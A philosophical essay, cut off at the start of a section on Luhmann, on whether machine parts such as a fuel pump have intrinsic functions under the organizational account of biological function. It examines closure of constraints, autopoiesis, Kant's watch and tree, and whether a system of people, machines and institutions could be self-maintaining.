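# Human-maintained machines and organizational closure: do people, machines and institutions form a self-maintaining whole?

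## What function, self-maintenance and closure mean

A part's function is what it is there to do, as opposed to everything it happens to do. A heart is for pumping blood, and a car's fuel pump is for moving petrol from the tank to the engine. The heart also thumps, and the pump hums and gets warm, but people don't regard these as their functions. A part can fail at its function, so a heart or fuel pump can be defective while still obeying the laws of physics.

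The body grows and repairs the heart it depends on, whereas people make a car's fuel pump and replace it when it wears out. Some philosophers conclude that the pump has only an extrinsic function, which depends on the purposes of designers and drivers, while the heart has an intrinsic function, which does not depend on what anyone wants. Others reply that the car is too small a unit to judge by, because people, machines and institutions keep one another going and may together form a self-maintaining whole, with the pump as one of its working parts. The dispute depends on what counts as a function and what counts as self-maintenance. Philosophers of biology have defined both precisely enough to test the definitions on cases.

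### Three theories of function

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) starts from two puzzles about functions. First, saying what a heart does seems to help explain why hearts exist, as if an effect could explain its own cause. Second, the same statement sets a standard that a particular heart can fail to meet.

Most philosophers have looked for the answer in history. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. This formula counts too many effects as functions. In a counterexample by Christopher Boorse, a hose leaks gas and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but knocking people out is not its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander narrowed the idea by appealing to natural selection. On their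 view, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier parts of its kind. Hearts are for pumping because ancestral hearts that pumped helped their owners survive and reproduce. This selected-effect theory easily explains malfunction, since a bad heart fails to do what selection kept hearts for. Mossio and colleagues object that a statement about function then carries no information about what the part is doing for the body now.

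In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed a causal-role theory of function that doesn't depend on why a part exists. On this theory, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, and the investigator picks the capacity. The theory treats the heart's contribution to circulation and the fuel pump's contribution to driving alike. But it also implies that moving air has a function in a hurricane, because it contributes to the hurricane's capacity to destroy houses, and few people would accept that. Carl Craver, who defends a version of the theory, accepts that the choice of capacity rests on background assumptions from outside the theory. That is reasonable for a physiologist who already knows what needs explaining, but it is little help in deciding whether a machine's functions are its own, because almost anything with organized parts has functions of this kind.

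The organizational account is an attempt to keep Wright's loop but place it in the present. On this account, a part has a function if it helps maintain a self-maintaining system that produces and maintains that part. The heart is literally there because it pumps blood. If it stopped, the body would die, and the heart would die with it. This explanation doesn't depend on ancestors or on the investigator's interests.

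### The conditions of 2009, and three cases

Mossio and colleagues spelled the account out in 2009 as three conditions. A part T of a system S has a function if and only if:

1. T contributes to maintaining the organization of S;
2. that organization, through the constraints it exerts, produces and maintains T;
3. S is organizationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures which each contribute to its upkeep in a different way.

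The heart meets the conditions for having a function. By pumping, it carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them and helps to hold temperature and acidity steady, which keeps the organism alive. The organism in turn grows and sustains the heart, along with many other organs that do other jobs. A contribution can count without being indispensable. Blind people survive, but an organism that loses its sight has to find food and move about in some other way, so its eyes were contributing to the particular way it kept itself alive. Reproductive organs are harder to account for because they do nothing to maintain the body that has them. The 2009 paper explains their function in terms of a larger system that lasts across generations.

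The second condition separates functional things from those that are only useful. Oxygen, food and gravity help keep an animal alive, but the animal's organization does not produce them, so on this account they are useful but have no function. A failing heart no longer meets the first condition, but its failure counts as a dysfunction because it belongs to a kind of part that does meet that condition in organisms of the same class.

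A candle flame also maintains itself, up to a point. It keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, vaporizes wax, and sets up a convection current that draws in oxygen and carries off the burnt gases. If it stopped doing these things, it would go out. Yet according to the 2009 paper, its components have no functions because the flame fails the third condition. However many chemicals take part, they all converge on one overall pattern, which does all the maintaining. The flame's several effects make this less obvious, and critics have contested it. But the condition requires the system to produce several structures, and a single structure with several effects does not meet it.

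If the system is the car, the fuel pump fails the second condition, because nothing in the car makes or repairs pumps. It arguably fails the first as well. Running the engine wears the car out, so the pump does more to help the car drive than to help it last.

Mossio and colleagues postpone a full treatment of artifacts, but they give two hints that support different views of them. In a note, they suggest that artifacts might be things that a self-maintaining organization produces but that do not depend on it for their continued maintenance. That description fits a gold ring much better than a fuel pump, which stays in service only as long as somebody looks after it. Elsewhere they allow that the heart's thumping could have a secondary function after all. Doctors listen to it to make diagnoses that help keep patients alive, so the noise contributes to a more complex form of self-maintenance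 that includes "socio-technical interactions". The nose has the same sort of secondary function in holding up eyeglasses. On their account, then, the loop that maintains a human body can include stethoscopes and the people who use them.

### Constraints and closure

Later versions of the account rest on a more exact idea of a constraint, a structure that channels a process while staying unchanged by it over the period considered, as a pipe channels water. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, defined it formally, and El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, restate the definition in two clauses. Take a process P and a structure C. C is a constraint on P, at the time scale on which P runs, if

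- P does not alter the properties of C that give C its effect (conservation), and
- P runs observably differently with C than without it (causal power).

Blood vessels are a good example of a constraint. Blood goes round the human body about three times a minute, and the layout of the vessels hardly changes in that time. Without vessels, as Mossio and colleagues observe, oxygen could in principle still diffuse to every cell at an adequate rate, but this is extremely unlikely. Constraints of this kind make very improbable things happen reliably, without making anything new physically possible.

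The time scale matters because nothing remains a constraint forever. An enzyme emerges unchanged from the reaction it speeds up, but over a longer period it degrades and the cell has to replace it. Replacement depends on other constraints, including the ribosomes that assemble proteins. El-Hani and colleagues call the enzyme in this relation the dependent constraint and the ribosome the enabling one. Many constraints have no such relation with the things they act on, as when a ramp steers a rolling ball that doesn't help maintain or replace the ramp.

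Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio used this relation in 2015 to define closure. As El-Hani and colleagues put it, a set of constraints realizes closure if every member depends directly on at least one other member and has at least one other member depending on it. In their chapter's diagram of five constraints, three both depend on and enable others, and these form the closed set. A fourth depends on the set without supporting it, and the fifth supports the set without depending on it. Those two link the system to other systems. Much of the disagreement about machines is over whether they belong to such a closed set or are connected to it in only one direction.

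Closure in this sense refers only to the circular dependence among constraints, so a closed system can still exchange any amount of matter and energy with its surroundings. An organism takes in food and releases heat and waste, and could not last long otherwise.

Taken literally, the definition requires less than the phrase "mutual dependence" suggests. Two bacteria that don't interact, considered together, also form a set in which every member has something that supports it and something that relies on it. So meeting the definition does not show that a collection is one system. Critics go further and question whether closure is a fact about the world or depends on where someone draws the boundary.

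In 2009, Mossio and colleagues used "organizational closure" for any circular relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes that generate it. They said a flame had closure but no functions, because it was undifferentiated. In 2013 they narrowed the term to mutual dependence among several constraints. A flame exerts only one constraint, its own overall shape and heat, so under the newer definition it maintains itself without closure. They also stopped listing differentiation as a separate requirement and counted a part as functional if it exerts a constraint that is subject to closure. A flame therefore still has no functions, but now because it lacks closure. The water cycle, perhaps self-maintaining but undifferentiated in the 2009 account, has no closure in the 2013 one, because clouds, rain and rivers do not act as constraints on one another.

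The newer sense is the one to apply to machines and institutions, since nearly any process that feeds itself would meet the older one. Mossio and Bich, who support the newer sense, concede in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (2014) that symbioses and ecosystems might realize closure, but they find closure beyond the biological realm "highly unlikely". It is unclear how far that counts against a combined system of people and machines, because such a system includes living organisms.

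### Autopoiesis

Autopoiesis, literally "self-production", is an older term for a closely related idea. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced it in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is one whose processes produce the components that carry on those processes and set the system's boundary. A cell is the standard example. Its metabolism makes the enzymes that run the metabolism and the membrane that encloses it. An allopoietic system, such as a car factory, produces something other than itself.

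Self-production requires more than stability, so a machine can regulate itself very well without coming close to producing itself. *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (Bich and Arnellos 2012) contrasts self-production, or autopoiesis, with W. Ross Ashby's cybernetics, which describes how systems of fixed components move from state to state and settle down. A thermostat fits Ashby's description because it holds a room at a steady temperature while its own parts stay the same. A cell's components, however, are always breaking down, and the cell lasts only by transforming and rebuilding them, which is why Bich and Arnellos treat instability as essential to autopoiesis.

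Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis requires a system to produce a boundary. Closure of constraints, as El-Hani and colleagues stress, identifies a system by how its constraints depend on one another, wherever its physical edge lies. A scattered population of people, power stations and repair shops could in principle satisfy the definition of closure but not that of autopoiesis, because it has no membrane.

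### What "intrinsic" can mean

Calling a function intrinsic can amount to any of three claims, and arguments about machines often slide from one to another.

Calling a function "intrinsic" may mean that it doesn't depend on someone assigning it. Gambarotto (2023), in *Teleology and mechanism*, sorts theories of function partly on this basis. Causal-role functions are ascribed relative to what a researcher wants to explain, whereas selected effects are objective, since selection took place whether or not anyone was interested. Gambarotto still classes selected effects as extrinsic, because they come from a process that extends beyond the organism, and reserves "intrinsic" for functions that rest on what a part contributes to the present system.

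That adds a separate claim, that the function serves a larger system that its bearer belongs to, as the heart's function serves the body. When defenders of the organizational account call a function intrinsic, they normally mean both things together: the part helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part, whatever any designer or user intends.

Neither of these implies that the function serves the bearer's own good. In a human embryo, cells between the developing fingers destroy themselves, which separates the fingers. This contributes to the embryo's development but does not benefit the cells. Some parts do get something back, as the heart does when the body repairs it, but the three conditions of 2009 do not address whether repair is good for a heart in the way that it is good for a patient. Mossio and colleagues say that a self-maintaining system's activity matters "for the system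 itself", since its existence depends on that activity, but they are describing the whole organism. An argument could therefore show that a fuel pump belongs to a closed system of people and machines, and so has a function that no user simply conferred on it, without giving any reason to think that things can go well or badly for the pump.

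## The argument that machines maintained from outside have no functions of their own

The argument that a fuel pump has no intrinsic function goes back to 1790, when Immanuel Kant compared a watch with a tree in the *Critique of Judgement*. Kant asked when people may treat a natural thing as organized for an end even though nobody designed it. He required that its parts be what they are because of their place in the whole, and that they produce one another's form.

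### Parts that move one another and parts that make one another

A watch meets the first of Kant's conditions, since a watchmaker shaped every wheel with the finished watch in mind. It fails the second because one wheel drives the next but no wheel makes another. A watch doesn't replace lost parts, correct faults in its original construction, repair itself when it goes wrong or assemble other watches out of raw material. A tree does the equivalent of all these things. It produces more trees of its kind, and it grows by converting what it takes in to its own sort of material. Its parts also sustain one another. The tree makes leaves that keep it alive, and repeatedly stripping them off kills it. Kant concluded that a machine has only "moving power", whereas an organism also has "formative power".

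The contrast between organisms and machines has to depend mostly on self-renewal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* reports Hannah Ginsborg's argument that, for Kant, complex artifacts also resist purely mechanical explanation, so that resistance alone can't set organisms apart.

Kant thought that human beings have to study organisms as if they had purposes. He didn't claim to have shown that they really do, and he left open whether blind mechanism could produce organisms. Defenders of the organizational account drop this caution. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains that they reinterpret Kant's idea so that living systems causally realize their own purposiveness. They keep his contrast between a watch and a tree, but they have to support it with evidence about how organisms work.

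Daniel Nicholson's *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013) uses the organizational account to distinguish organisms from machines. In Nicholson's terms, an organism is intrinsically purposive because its activity serves to maintain its own organization, whereas a machine is extrinsically purposive because it works towards ends that its makers or users set. Someone outside the machine has to build it, notice when a component is failing and replace that component in time.

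Nicholson accepts that parts of machines have functions, as parts of organisms do. He borrows the philosopher Peter McLaughlin's comparison of an elephant's heart with the pump in an air conditioner. The heart's pumping is good for the elephant, but the elephant itself isn't for anything. The pump is good for the air conditioner, which in turn is good for its owner. So a whole machine has a function, but a whole organism doesn't.

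An organism's influence over its parts also goes beyond repair. In experiments from the 1940s that Nicholson describes, newt embryos with extra sets of chromosomes grew larger but fewer cells. A cross-section of a kidney duct contained five to eight cells in embryos with one set of chromosomes, three to five in embryos with the usual two, and one to three in embryos with five, but the duct was the same size in all of them. The newts' parts came to fit the whole while they were forming, whereas a watchmaker has to decide the size of every wheel in advance.

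Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a machine has purposes of its own. In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics argued that a target-seeking torpedo was purposive in the same way as an animal. Nicholson responds with the example of a mechanical duck that the engineer Vaucanson exhibited in the eighteenth century. The duck swallowed grain and later excreted, but an examination after Vaucanson's death showed that the droppings did not come from the grain and had been loaded into the tail before each performance.

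Nothing a thermostat does helps to preserve it, and it goes on existing when someone switches it off. Nicholson argues that an organism can't be switched off without losing its structure. Frozen embryos are a difficult case for this argument, because they survive for years with their chemistry almost stopped. But they survive this way only in deep cold. At body temperature an embryo, unlike a stopped watch, has to keep working to stay intact.

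### What a computer would have to make

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Johannes Jaeger (2023) applies the same reasoning to computers, even though they can behave far more like living things than a duck or a torpedo can. Jaeger argues that a proper agent sets and pursues its own goals, and that only an autopoietic system, which manufactures itself, can do this. Its first goal, to go on existing, arises from manufacturing itself, so nobody has to supply it. The agent must also act in ways that suit its surroundings, guided by some kind of prediction, though this can be as simple as the mechanism that steers a bacterium towards food.

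Jaeger adds that an agent can't have separate hardware and software. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run many programs, but a cell has no such division. Its genes specify the enzymes that read and copy the genes, and those enzymes fold into working shape only in chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. To match this, an algorithm would have to "generate its own hardware, according to its own intrinsic goals and specifications". Jaeger thinks that would take an architecture nobody yet knows how to design, a way of computing that doesn't isolate software from hardware, and much more adaptable materials. Putting the program into a robot wouldn't be enough, because people would still provide the sensors, motors and the rules that connect them to the software. Finally, an agent has to live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where problems aren't defined in advance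 and it has to pick out what matters to its survival.

Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, and researchers have done this in simple grid-based models. But a simulated cell that makes simulated enzymes does not make or repair any part of the computer that runs it.

Some parts of Jaeger's case are weaker than this one. Jaeger repeatedly points out that people supply an algorithm's objectives. But if biologists built a living cell from scratch, they would choose its organization too, and Nicholson holds that such a cell would act on its own behalf as long as it went on to produce and maintain itself. So having a designer can't be what prevents a system from doing so. Jaeger also infers that current kinds of AI are extremely unlikely to reach general intelligence, but the paper's account of what these systems can do is out of date. The point about self-manufacture doesn't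 depend on that account, because a system could outperform every human scientist and still rely on a chip factory and technicians for every processor it ran on.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A part has an intrinsic function only if it helps maintain a system that in turn produces and maintains the part.
2. Machines do not produce and maintain their own parts. People do it for them.
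3. For a part of a machine, the system that counts is the machine, and the people who look after it are outside that system.
4. So the parts of machines have no intrinsic functions.
5. They do have functions of some kind, since a pump can fail at its job.
6. Those functions must therefore be extrinsic, and come from the purposes of makers and users.

The first premise is the organizational account itself, so anyone who prefers a selected-effects or causal-role account of function can reject the argument at the start. The premise also doesn't show that organisms have interests and machines lack them, though Nicholson's language suggests this. Louisa Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argues that McLaughlin's version of the account depends on the value judgement that persistence is the only good for a living system. If Holt is right, causal facts alone can't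 establish that organisms have interests.

Premise 2 is a claim of fact, and small exceptions don't overturn it. Some computer memory corrects its own errors, but it doesn't rebuild the circuits that do the correcting. Some tyres seal their own punctures, but they don't replace the sealant they use up. As long as repair runs in only one direction, the machine has some part that nothing in it maintains, so it lacks organizational closure.

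A bolder objection is that computing machines are already closed. Villalobos and Dewhurst argued in 2018 that a thermostat and the house it heats control their own state through a feedback loop, and that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, does the same with the tape it reads and writes. Daniel Estrada replies in *Conscious Enactive Computation* (2018) that thermostats and houses don't build themselves. He proposes a different kind of closure, in which a system passes through a series of states and returns to an earlier one. Computers and organisms both do this, but so does water that freezes and thaws, Estrada's own example, and the water hasn't made or repaired anything. This kind of closure is too easy to achieve to cast doubt on premise 2.

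### Making, repairing and supplying

"Maintained from outside" can mean that people make machines, repair them, or supply them with fuel, power and oil. Organisms can receive all of these services from outside without losing their functions. This raises the question of which services the argument depends on.

Dependence on outside supplies is the easiest reason to rule out, because organisms need supplies too. The difference that matters is how the supplies are used. Kant's tree turns raw material into its own wood and leaves, whereas an engine burns petrol without turning any of it into engine parts. Anything that does become part of a machine usually arrives as a finished spare part.

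Being made from outside doesn't remove intrinsic function either. The artificial cell shows this for whole systems, and a transplanted heart shows it for parts. The heart grew in someone else's body, yet it now pumps for the patient, whose body keeps it alive. Kant described a similar case, a bud that goes on growing after a gardener grafts it onto another tree. The 2009 conditions require the system to produce the part as well as maintain it. Read strictly, they implausibly imply that the transplanted heart has no function in its new body. The natural remedy is to count the constant renewal of the heart's tissue as production.

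Being repaired from outside does not by itself deprive a thing of its own functions either. A surgeon who sets a broken leg lines up the bone, but the body knits it together, and the leg does not become an instrument of the surgeon's purposes. A watch differs because the repairer does all the work, and nothing inside the watch takes over if the repairer stops. Repair therefore matters more to the argument than any other service, but only because machines do so little of it themselves.

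### Crops that depend on people

Some crops depend on people as much as a watch does. Maize kernels stay on the cob inside a husk, so maize would soon die out if nobody sowed it. Seedless bananas have to be grown from offshoots, which growers plant. *Produced to Use*, a paper on the nature of artifacts, cites Dan Sperber's (2007) argument that cultivated plants and domesticated animals are artifacts too. Yet a maize leaf is plainly for capturing light and a root for taking up water, whatever the farmer wants from the plant. If dependence on people removed intrinsic function, the leaf and root would have lost these functions.

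Limiting how much dependence is allowed wouldn't help. Helena Siipi describes a range of human influence that runs from deep-sea organisms, which people affect only indirectly, to transgenic laboratory animals, some of them the result of long product development. Cultivated plants fall in between. There is no obvious point on this range at which an animal's liver or a plant's roots would stop working for the organism.

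The best reply starts from the difference between maintaining a population and maintaining a body. On Eat This Podcast (2025), Robert Spengler, who has written a book on domestication, describes cultivation as people maintaining populations of plants or animals. A farmer plants the kernel and perhaps waters and weeds, but the seedling builds its own roots and leaves and heals its own wounds.

The same is true of plants that people have to clone. VitisGen3's *Seedlessness in grapes* explains that wild grapevines can grow roots from points along their stems and so establish genetically identical daughter plants. Growers of seedless grapes use this ability when they cut a length of stem and plant it, and the stem grows the roots.

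Nicholson writes in a footnote that people who grow crops "hijack" the plant's activity so that it performs additional functions for their benefit. The plant's organs still keep their own functions. Kant made a similar distinction: the internal form of a blade of grass is enough to make people judge it in terms of ends, whether or not an ox eats the grass and a person eats the ox. Wild organisms also serve one another's ends. Holt counts many of these relations as extrinsic but argues that they differ fundamentally from the extrinsic purposes of artifacts.

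This reply works better for leaves and roots than for fruit. Sperber, who thinks domesticated plants have biological, cultural and artifactual functions all at once, asks how these interact in a seedless grape. The flesh of a wild grape attracts birds, which scatter the seeds. People enjoy the flesh of a seedless grape, so they tend the vine and plant cuttings from it. The fruit therefore helps maintain the vine and its descendants through the growers. If that gives the fruit an intrinsic function, a part's contribution to maintaining its system can pass through people. The vine still makes the grape itself, whereas a car depends on people both for its upkeep and for new parts. The pump helps the car last mainly by giving the owner a reason to look after it, and a mechanic fits the next pump.

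Anyone who gives this reply has to concede that a machine is disqualified because nothing inside it produces or rebuilds its parts, not because it receives outside help. This makes the argument stronger, since it no longer implies that a maize leaf has no functions, but it now rules out only the kinds of machines people have built so far. A machine that rebuilt its own parts out of raw material could have functions of its own, even if engineers had designed it and somebody had to keep it supplied. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar position in *A Matter of Time*. They regard externally assigned purpose as typical of conventional artifacts, but they don't think this contrast alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

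### Whether people are outside the machine

The argument now depends more on premise 3, because a heart doesn't produce or repair itself unaided either. Nicholson says that an organ considered alone resembles a machine, since it depends on something outside itself, the whole organism, for its production and repair. Nobody concludes that hearts have no intrinsic functions, because the relevant system is the body. The fuel pump lacks an intrinsic function only if the relevant system is no bigger than the car.

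Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, accept that artifacts belong to a kind of loop. An artifact typically exists because of its effects, but only because someone outside it expects those effects and makes it to produce them. Gambarotto and Mossio call this purposiveness extrinsic because the loop extends beyond the artifact and passes through a person with their own goals. Kant's example is a house that brings in rent, which someone built because they expected that income, whereas a tree's leaves feed its trunk without anyone having to foresee it.

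This difference is real, but it doesn't settle where the system ends. Someone who cooks a meal because they expect it to relieve their hunger also completes a loop through an expectation, and their stomach's function is no less intrinsic. A defender of premise 3 will answer that the expectation and the stomach belong to the same organism, whereas the driver and the fuel pump do not. That answer assumes that the organism's boundary is the one that matters. Kant allowed at least one exception, writing that the two sexes of a species together make up an organizing whole, although not one organized in a single body.

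## The argument that people and machines together form the closed system

The natural reply to Nicholson is to look for a larger system that the fuel pump belongs to, as a heart belongs to a body. A car can't replace its own pump, but a car, its driver, a mechanic and a parts factory together perhaps could. If that larger system maintains itself, and the pump contributes to that maintenance, the pump has an intrinsic function.

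### From organisms to artifacts and institutions

In 2009, Mossio and colleagues expected their theory to give a single account of function for living things and artifacts, although they left artifacts for later. They explained reproductive organs by describing a larger, second-order self-maintaining system whose functional parts are individual organisms, and they suggested that ecosystems might be another such system. This is a precedent for arguing that people and their machines might form one too. However, Mossio and colleagues admitted that nobody had yet worked out a theory of second-order systems, and the argument about people and machines still lacks one.

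Social institutions seem to have functions, although natural selection didn't produce them. McLaughlin's 2001 book on function argues that anyone who accepts this is "committed to the existence of some such feedback mechanism" (quoted in Artiga 2011, *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*), meaning one that produces or reproduces the institutions. This doesn't show that any particular institution has such feedback, but it implies that people who attribute functions to courts or customs should be able to find it.

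Artiga ultimately rejects the organizational account but describes how it might extend to artifacts. Organisms, cultural practices and machines all stay intact over time because something restores them. Organisms and cultural practices are repaired from within, whereas machines need human action from outside, but in all three the parts and the whole take part in a process of regeneration. On this view, Nicholson is still right about who does the repairs. The reply is incomplete unless the people are parts of the system, because a car with an external mechanic doesn't maintain itself.

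Krohs (2008), in *Co-Designing Social Systems by Designing Technical Artifacts*, includes both people and machines in the system. Krohs uses the concept of a socio-technical system, which researchers at the Tavistock Institute introduced in a study of a coal mine. The mine consists of machines, workers, an administration and the regular dealings among them. Krohs argues that a whole machine has a function only within a system of this kind. Peter Achinstein had held that people can understand what a mousetrap is for without identifying any system it belongs to. Krohs replies that a mousetrap has no function unless it belongs to a system in which somebody may use it to catch mice. If the trap is too badly designed to work, catching mice is only its intended function, and Krohs compares a merely intended function to a forged coin, which isn't money.

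But Krohs doesn't require the system to maintain itself. On this theory, a part's function is its contribution to a capacity of a system designed by people or evolution. The design determines which types of part the system has and how they fit together. A coal mine has the capacity to produce coal, and it could do that very well while wearing out its machinery and its miners. Krohs therefore gives a reason to put people and machines in one system, but not to think that the system is closed.

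In *Social Organisms. Hegel's Organizational View of Social Functions*, James (2020) looks for closure in G. W. F. Hegel's theory of the state. James applies the three conditions of 2009 to the state's organs. The legislature works out general aims, the crown makes the final decision, and the executive applies it to particular cases. As Hegel describes them, these powers check one another, but each also depends on the others to do its work, and together they maintain the state's ability to form a will and act on it. James presents this as an idealized model and treats whether real social systems have this kind of closure as an open, empirical question. Hegel accepted that some states fall short.

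### A town's upkeep, arrow by arrow

Hegel's model leaves out machines. To include them, we can model a town with a power station, a waterworks, a repair crew and a utility office. An arrow runs from one to another wherever the first helps keep the second in existence or in repair. Merely supplying something that the other uses up is not enough, because petrol fuels an engine without maintaining it.

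| Part | What it helps keep up | What helps keep it up |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | The waterworks, by running drains that stop the pump hall from flooding; the office, by earning the money for its wages | The crew, which replaces worn parts; the waterworks, whose cooling water prevents damage from overheating |
| Waterworks | The station, by cooling it; the crew, by providing drinking water | The crew, which mends pumps and pipes; the station, which powers the drains |
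| Repair crew | The station and the waterworks | The office, which recruits, trains and pays it; the waterworks, which provides drinking water |
| Utility office | The crew | The station, whose electricity the office sells |

Every part of the town has at least one arrow leaving it and one arriving, and the arrows connect all four parts. The second condition is needed because two bacteria that never interact would also meet the first. The office pays the crew, the crew repairs the station, and the station earns the money that keeps the office open. The waterworks is linked to this loop by its exchanges with the station and the crew.

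All four parts meet the first of the three conditions, because each helps maintain the town's organization. A part doesn't have to be indispensable to meet this condition. If the station closed, the townspeople could still draw water from wells and light lamps. Mossio and colleagues call each way that a system of a given kind can keep itself going a "regime of self-maintenance", and the station has its function in the electrified regime.

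The four parts also do different jobs, so the town meets the third condition, differentiation. Artiga points out a loophole in that condition as Mossio and colleagues wrote it. If a stick and a leaf got caught in the water cycle and helped keep it going, the cycle would then have differentiated parts, so every drop of water in it would gain a function too. Artiga closes the loophole by requiring the thing with the function to be one of the differentiated parts. Then the town's pumps and pipes can have functions without every litre of water in the pipes having one.

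The second condition, that the organization produces and maintains the part, is harder to meet. The crew maintains the station, but the new turbine blades arrive as finished parts from a factory elsewhere. Getting finished parts from outside also counted against the car.

A defender could require only that the system maintain its parts, not that it produce them. Closure would then be very easy to achieve. A commuter who drives to work and spends some of the wages on spare parts would already form a closed system with the car. The better option is to include the factory, its suppliers and the customers who keep them in business. This fully meets the production requirement, but it makes the self-maintaining system something closer to an industrial economy, with the town serving only as a simplified picture of one part of it.

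The utility office doesn't produce human beings either. On Krohs's account, the designers of a socio-technical system set out positions and the qualifications for them, and managers fill vacancies with people who meet them. So the office produces and maintains the crew as a trained team, which continues when a member retires. The members themselves are organisms, and their own bodies do most of their maintenance.

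The fuel pump can now be part of the system. Suppose it belongs to the crew's van. The pump feeds the engine, the van carries the crew to burst pipes, and the crew replaces the pump when it fails. On this account, the pump has an intrinsic function, provided that the wider economy that makes the pumps is closed.

Establishing this requires the whole chain. Krohs argues that the parts of a machine are also parts of the socio-technical system, but that their functions don't automatically carry over to it. People's excretory organs are not the excretory organs of society, even if their products end up as fertilizer. An identical pump in a collector's car that never leaves the garage would have no intrinsic function, because the collector pays for the car's upkeep and the car does nothing to maintain the collector or anything else. Two pumps from the same production line can therefore differ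 in function because their owners use the cars differently. This is surprising, but Krohs's treatment of the mousetrap has the same consequence.

### A statue and a slot machine

The crew might also look after a statue in the town square, washing it and repairing frost damage, but the statue would support nothing in return. Such a statue meets the second condition about as well as the power station does, but it fails the first, so it has no intrinsic function. It isn't defective, though, because other statues of this kind don't contribute anything either.

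Someone might object that the statue does have an arrow leaving it, because it encourages civic pride and proud residents pay their bills on time. But the objector has to show that the town's upkeep would go differently without the statue. If a guess about morale were enough, almost everything people look after would meet the first condition.

Most people would still say that the statue is for something, such as commemorating the town's founder. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) can explain this more easily, because it defines a thing's function as its contribution to an activity that an agent carries out in pursuit of a goal. The residents want to remember the founder, and the statue helps them do it. Nahas argues that the organizational account can explain artifacts only by showing that they are directly or indirectly self-maintaining. The power station can count as indirectly self-maintaining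 within a large enough system, but the statue can't. So even if the reply to Nicholson succeeds, it establishes intrinsic functions for only some of the things people make and look after, and the rest have extrinsic functions or none.

A slot machine in one of the town's bars is a different case, because its owner uses the takings to pay for its electricity, repairs and eventual replacement. The players lose more than they can afford, and some stop paying their water bills. The machine has no function for the town, because it doesn't help maintain the organization of the station, waterworks, crew and office, and if anything weakens it.

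But the machine, its owner and a mechanic form their own loop. The machine brings in money, the money keeps the owner in business and the mechanic employed, and the two of them keep the machine running. If that business and its suppliers form a closed system, then the machine has the function of taking money from players, and a machine that pays out too much is malfunctioning. If the council then taxes the takings and spends the tax on the repair crew, the machine also has a function for the town, even while it ruins some residents.

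A defender of the account should accept all of this. The hooks on a tapeworm's head have a function for the tapeworm, but that doesn't make tapeworms good. Harm to people counts against a machine's having a function only if it stops the machine from contributing to the system's upkeep. The drawback is that proving something has an intrinsic function gives nobody a reason to keep it.

The slot machine also helps with Artiga's objection to the organizational account in general. The account is supposed to explain why a part exists by what it does. But a deaf person's body maintains their ears just as it would if they could hear. Artiga concludes that the body maintains ears because they are there, and that only a history of selection can link an organ's existence to its particular effect. The slot machine has that link without any evolutionary history. The owner pays for repairs because the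 machine makes money, and would get rid of it if it no longer did. In this respect, well-managed machines fit the account better than ears do.

Those who agree with Nicholson can still call this link extrinsic, as Gambarotto and Mossio would, because it depends on what the owner expects. This objection works only if the owner is outside the system.

Malfunction is harder to account for in both organisms and machines. Artiga argues that if a part has a function only while it contributes, a stalled turbine has no function and so can't be failing to perform one. Mossio and colleagues avoid this by assigning functions to kinds of part, so the turbine is defective because turbines of its kind generate power. Artiga replies that the turbine's function then depends on what other turbines do, when the account was meant to rest on what the part is doing now. Krohs's idea of design offers a way to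 identify the turbine's kind, since the drawings and parts list determine that whether or not it turns. But this makes the standard for a working turbine depend partly on a design, and an intrinsic function was supposed to hold regardless of what any designer intends.

### Why the power station has no good of its own

Suppose the reply overcomes these difficulties, and the economy around the town is a closed system. The power station then has a function in that system, but it doesn't follow that the station has a good of its own, which would make breakdowns bad for it and repairs good for it.

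If the office found a cheaper supply of electricity and sold the station for scrap, the town's organization would go on as before, perhaps more securely. Under the account, the station had to meet the standard of generating power while it ran, but no standard required the town to preserve it. The crew repaired the station only as long as that helped keep the town going. James finds the same dependence in Hegel's view of organs such as the heart, which have, in a phrase James borrows from the philosopher David Oderberg, "no life of their own".

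The members of the repair crew, by contrast, have a good of their own that does not come from their place in the system, and they would keep it if the office dismissed them. A dangerous night shift may help the town and still be bad for the person who works it, and that person may be better off in another job.

The whole system may have a good of its own, even if the station doesn't. McLaughlin thinks that a self-reproducing system benefits from what its parts do. Holt quotes his remark that it is "a purely contingent state of affairs" that the machines people have made so far have no good of their own. A machine that reproduced itself could have one, and by the same reasoning so could a self-reproducing town. Mossio and Bich are more guarded, but they concede, in a passage Holt also quotes, that if systems outside biology turned out to constrain themselves as organisms do, those systems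 would have purposes too.

Neither position shows that survival is good for the town. Nahas reports an objection by Corti, a critic of the organizational account, that facts about what a closed system needs to exist don't imply any norms. Someone would have to argue separately that the system's existence has value. When Mossio and colleagues say that a self-maintaining system "must" behave in certain ways, they mean that it would otherwise cease to exist. A company town that held its repair crew in debt bondage might meet that requirement for generations, yet its survival could be bad for nearly everyone who lived there.

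## Luhmann's social systems and the dispute over autopoiesis beyond the cell

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who died in 1998, produced the most fully developed theory of society as a self-producing system. He took the term autopoiesis from Maturana and Varela and argued that society produces itself entirely out of communications. If he was right, society is closed, but its parts do not include people or machines, and so exclude repair crews and power stations. To count a power station as a working part of society, one would need a theory that places people and machines inside the same closed whole.

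### Communications instead of people

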